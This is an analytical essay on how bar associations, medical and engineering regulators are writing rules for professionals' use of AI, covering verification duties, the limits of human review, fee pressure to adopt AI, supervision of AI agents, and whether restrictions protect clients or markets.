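Rule-writers can often avoid the problem by describing the risky act instead of the tool. Florida's rule on signatures makes whoever signs a filing vouch that its authorities exist. The rule doesn't have to define AI, and it applies equally to a case that an associate misremembered. Morris, who wanted California to match verification to risk, likewise praised the June draft for treating AI as a form of technology.

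### A national framework

In August 2026, a New York City Bar Association committee on start-up companies and venture capital proposed a way to decide which documents AI should draft. Clio's *Beyond the NYC Bar's AI Framework* lists its five factors:

- whether the document follows a standard form;
- how complex it is;
- how far the lawyer has to tailor it to the client;
- how often the firm has produced one before;
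- how much negotiation the lawyer expects.

The committee rated non-disclosure agreements and board minutes highly suitable for AI, job offer letters moderately suitable, and shareholder and merger agreements poorly suited.

Clio, which sells software to law firms, disputes several of the ratings. It argues that offer letters are riskier than the committee thought, because they can involve stock, non-compete clauses and the employment laws of several states. It would rate operating agreements for small companies as more suitable, because a program that already has the client's tax plans has most of the information it needs. Clio has an obvious interest in the second point, but the disagreement shows a weakness in any such list, because the right rating depends on the information the tool has as well as on the type of document. The ABA's technology comment took more than four years to reach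 half the states. If a national list of suitable documents spread as slowly, it would be out of date long before half the states adopted it.

The committee also called for national rules, and Clio replies that the country has no national regulator of lawyers to enforce them. That is a good objection to a binding national code but a weaker one to a short model text, because 40 states adopted the ABA's comment without any regulator making them. A model comment on checking and supervising AI could spread the same way if the ABA put the ratings in guidance instead.

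### Writing guidance to be replaced

Rhode Island labelled its guidelines "interim" and expects to keep revising them. The New York State Bar Association's committee put short operative guidelines before a much longer commentary, so the association could revise its advice on, say, meeting recorders without changing the guidelines. California replaced its 2023 guidance after 30 months, and its staff asked the board to withdraw the old version. Withdrawal is worth copying, because a lawyer who found the 2023 text through a search engine would otherwise get no advice about AI agents.

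A promise to update is easy to forget, and Rhode Island set no date for its update. Colorado's legislature set an expiry date of 1 September 2029 for a 2026 law that stops people who are not lawyers from owning law firms or sharing in their fees. Kevin Cheney and Jason Wesoky of the Colorado Trial Lawyers Association told other lawyers that the expiry date would let the state revisit the law as the market changed.

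An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep a rule, but the rule disappears if nobody acts. Expiry dates therefore suit restrictions that depend on what the tools can do today, but not lasting duties such as checking that a cited case exists. If the Florida Bar's proposed ban on negotiation by AI agents expired after two years, the Bar would have to show in 2029 that agents still negotiated badly or let the ban lapse.

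### How much human review catches

Nearly every norm on using AI relies on a competent person to catch the AI's mistakes, and so do rules well outside the professions. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes a bill, passed by the state's legislature in 2026, that would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would need a person to corroborate the result.

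In experiments, planted errors in AI advice misled the Pakistani doctors despite their 20 hours of AI training, and wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to complete six tasks with an OpenAI reasoning model, with a legal tool that draws on real source documents, or without AI. Both tools improved the work. Students using the reasoning model submitted more invented material than students without AI, while those using the legal tool submitted about the same amount. So the choice of tool may protect clients more than reminding lawyers to check its output. The participants were students, though, and newer models invent less.

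Relying on AI may also weaken the skill that review depends on. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. A related worry is that beginners will not develop the skill, since an engineer who has never sized a beam will be a poor judge of a program's choice. Drawing on interviews with people in engineering, the ACEC Research Institute reports that AI is changing how engineers develop professional judgement and that firms will have to rethink training and mentoring.

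Review can even make results worse once the AI is good enough. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's wrong answers but also mistakes 10% of its right answers for errors and replaces them with wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers:

| Share of AI answers that are right | Wrong before review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
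| 90% | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 99 | 103 |

With these invented rates, review stops helping once the AI is right about 86% of the time. The remedy is for the reviewer to change only answers she can show to be wrong. If that cuts the share of correct answers she wrongly changes to 1%, she leaves about 30 errors per 1,000 answers instead of 115 when the AI is 95% accurate. The 46 physicians in the trial on false reliance often overruled good advice.

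A duty to "review" AI output is therefore too vague to offer much protection. A better norm would specify which facts reviewers must check against a source, such as citations, doses and loads, and what they should do when they disagree with the AI. If the disagreement is over a diagnosis, they could order another test or ask a second doctor. Firms could also plant errors in a few drafts each month to measure what their reviewers catch, which would be more informative than requiring careful reading.

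Records of AI use would help regulators see whether a review took place. Clio proposes that bar associations tell lawyers to keep their prompts, intermediate drafts and final documents, much as they already regulate records of clients' money. North Carolina's engineering board asks for something similar. Clio has an interest in this because its own product keeps such records, but the idea is sound. After a complaint, an investigator could see that a lawyer filed the AI's draft four minutes after receiving it. But the records would contain many client confidences, and they could not prove that a lawyer who kept a draft open for an hour had read it.

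### When not using AI becomes incompetence

Rhode Island's comparison of generative AI with email suggests that not using the technology becomes incompetence in stages. Under the guidelines, lawyers don't have to use generative AI now, but those who remain ignorant of what it can do may already be breaching their duty of competence. Similarly, under the guidelines for judges, the duty of diligence "does not presently compel" the use of AI.

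The comparison with email is imperfect because clients noticed at once when a lawyer without email was hard to reach, but they usually can't tell whether AI would have improved a contract. The pressure to adopt AI will therefore come mostly through price.

The Colorado Bar Association's task force ties fees to the market price, and it expects AI to change the market's view of how long a task should take. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends five hours writing discovery requests that a colleague finishes in one hour with AI. Her $1,500 bill is honest, but by the task force's reasoning it may still be an overcharge. The fee rule doesn't require her to use AI, since she could comply by charging $300 and doing the work by hand, but she would then earn $300 for five hours of work instead of one.

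This route also doesn't require a judgement about a lawyer's skill, so it may affect lawyers well before any regulator calls it incompetent not to use AI. The task force lists complaints, exhibit lists and first-pass document review as candidates for flat fees, but would keep hourly or value-based pricing for depositions, settlement negotiations and trials. It notes that the fee rule considers skill, difficulty and results as well as time, and that a badly scoped flat fee can tempt a lawyer to do too little. Its report cautions that individual recommendations may not have every member's support.

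In medicine the argument rests on accuracy. A Microsoft study in *Science* (October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. If both worked through the same hard cases, only the AI was right in at least 47 of every 100, and only the physician in at most 17.

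But simulated cases leave out much of ordinary practice. Medical journals choose hard cases that are unusual and have a settled answer, whereas many real patients have nothing serious wrong or never get a firm diagnosis. Real patients forget symptoms, misdescribe them or leave out embarrassing ones. The study measured generalists, who would normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a specialist. A correct diagnosis helps the patient only if treatment follows. Microsoft was also testing its own system.

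The results support a narrow norm, that a doctor who is stuck on a difficult case should consult a good diagnostic system, as she would consult a colleague. They don't show that a family doctor is negligent if she treats a sore throat without AI. The emergency figures are harder to dismiss, because those cases were closer to everyday work. But before a medical board treated not using AI in emergency care as a failing, it would need trials showing that real patients do better when their doctors use the system.

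A duty to use AI could also hurt people who depend on small practices. The task force found that solo lawyers may gain the most from AI but often can't afford the most secure products. A solo lawyer who feared discipline for not using AI might paste client files into an open consumer chatbot and breach confidentiality. The norm should therefore depend on whether competent peers ordinarily use AI for the task, with tools that the practitioner can realistically get. In the ACEC Research Institute's interviews, many participants thought that engineering firms ran a greater long-term risk from failing to adapt than from adopting AI too quickly. They were describing a commercial risk, and some of them sell or advise on AI. A firm can lose clients because it is slow to adapt without being incompetent.

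### Who supervises an agent

The Colorado task force distinguishes an agentic system, which uses tools and takes steps across several programs, from an autonomous one, which keeps acting with little human intervention. It worries most about systems that combine broad permissions, little supervision and weak safeguards. It recommends limiting what an agent can access, logging what it does, and requiring it to stop at certain points for a person's approval.

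Where those approval points are placed matters. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day in a lawyer's accounts, 15 of which, such as emails and filings, leave the firm. At a minute each, approving all 200 would take her three hours and twenty minutes, and she would soon be clicking without reading. Approving only the 15 would take 15 minutes, but she would miss what the agent never brought to her. If it files away an email containing a settlement deadline, nothing leaves the firm, so no approval point triggers. California's guidance also warns that agents that order tasks and rank issues can end up shaping strategy. A lawyer who uses an agent should sample what it set aside, too.

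Regulators also have to decide which tasks AI agents may never do. Robert reports that Florida's proposed opinion would rule out depositions, negotiations and any activity that calls for the lawyer's own judgement. A strict reading would forbid an agent to sort a lawyer's documents, because deciding whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit calls for some judgement. On a looser reading, Florida's standard is much like California's test of meaningful supervision.

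Professions would write better rules on AI if they separated two reasons for reserving a task for people. One is that AI does the task badly, which should matter less as the tools improve. The other is that someone is entitled to have a person decide. Rhode Island's judges may consult AI-generated text but should never rely on it when drafting orders and decisions. That rule would make sense even if AI wrote better decisions than judges, because the parties have a right to a ruling from the person who holds the office. The argument for having a person take a deposition rests mostly on AI's current limits, while a client deciding whether to plead guilty is arguably entitled to a person's advice.

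Under every proposal, the professional who deploys an agent stays responsible for it, which raises the question of how much control she has over it. The task force reports that lawyers are already building their own agents without their firms' oversight. A large firm can hire people to examine such systems, but a solo lawyer depends on what the vendor tells her. Madeleine Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* describes how the nearest human can end up absorbing the blame for an automated system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Norms should therefore hold a professional responsible for choosing, limiting, testing and stopping the agent. The vendor should be responsible for defects she could not have found, though a legislature or a court would have to establish that rule.

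A competence standard written for people is poorly suited to software that acts alone. A fault in a widely used program affects every user's patients at about the same time, whereas a doctor's misconception harms only her own. Licensing also relies on people's skills staying much the same from one month to the next, but an AI system can change in that time. Evidence of competence therefore applies only to the version tested, and the 250 reviewed renewals in Utah's pilot show little about a later model. California's guidance leaves the retesting to each lawyer, but a vendor could do it far more efficiently, once for each update, if a regulator required it to publish the results.

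### Protecting clients or protecting the market

Many professionals who want to keep control of AI think clients need an adviser with no other loyalty. Colorado's law on law-firm ownership rests on that idea. As Cheney and Wesoky summarised its findings, outsiders' financial interests threaten lawyers' loyalty, confidentiality and independence, and giving outsiders even a small share of the profits damages public trust. A similar argument applies to AI agents, since a company that owns the software may prefer a quick settlement to a good one.

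Critics reply that such rules also keep competitors out. One law firm and some groups that work on access to justice opposed the Colorado law, and the legislature added an exception for flat-fee services at the urging of LegalZoom and others. For people who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to AI is usually no help. The Colorado task force heard that people without lawyers are already using AI to file well-written appeals, and that courts are seeing cases with merit that might not otherwise have been brought. The task force also describes an AI tool that Stanford researchers built inside the Los Angeles Superior Court to look for defects in default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond. As many as 40% of default judgments in debt-collection cases contain errors that should have prevented the judgment.

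Opening the market has had mixed results. According to the task force's report, which is also in the Colorado Supreme Court committee's agenda, Arizona dropped its ban on outside ownership in 2020 and has licensed about 150 businesses. Cheney and Wesoky object that many of them handle injury claims and mass lawsuits, which are already profitable. In Utah, the number of businesses in a more closely supervised scheme fell from 39 in 2022 to about 11 in late 2025. The Utah figures come from Todd Burnham, who also has a stake because he runs a law firm and wants Colorado to issue guidance on companies that let outside investors finance law firms' business services.

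A restriction is better judged by whether it varies with the risk to the client than by its motive, because the same rule can protect both clients and professionals' incomes. Florida's proposed ban on AI negotiation would treat a dispute over a dented bumper like a claim for a lifelong injury. The Colorado task force, by contrast, wants to pilot guided software for people without lawyers who have small car-damage claims, where fault is clear and nobody was hurt. If one state adopted both proposals, the owner of the dented car could pursue her claim with software alone, but she could not pay a lawyer a modest fee to supervise an AI agent that negotiated it for her.
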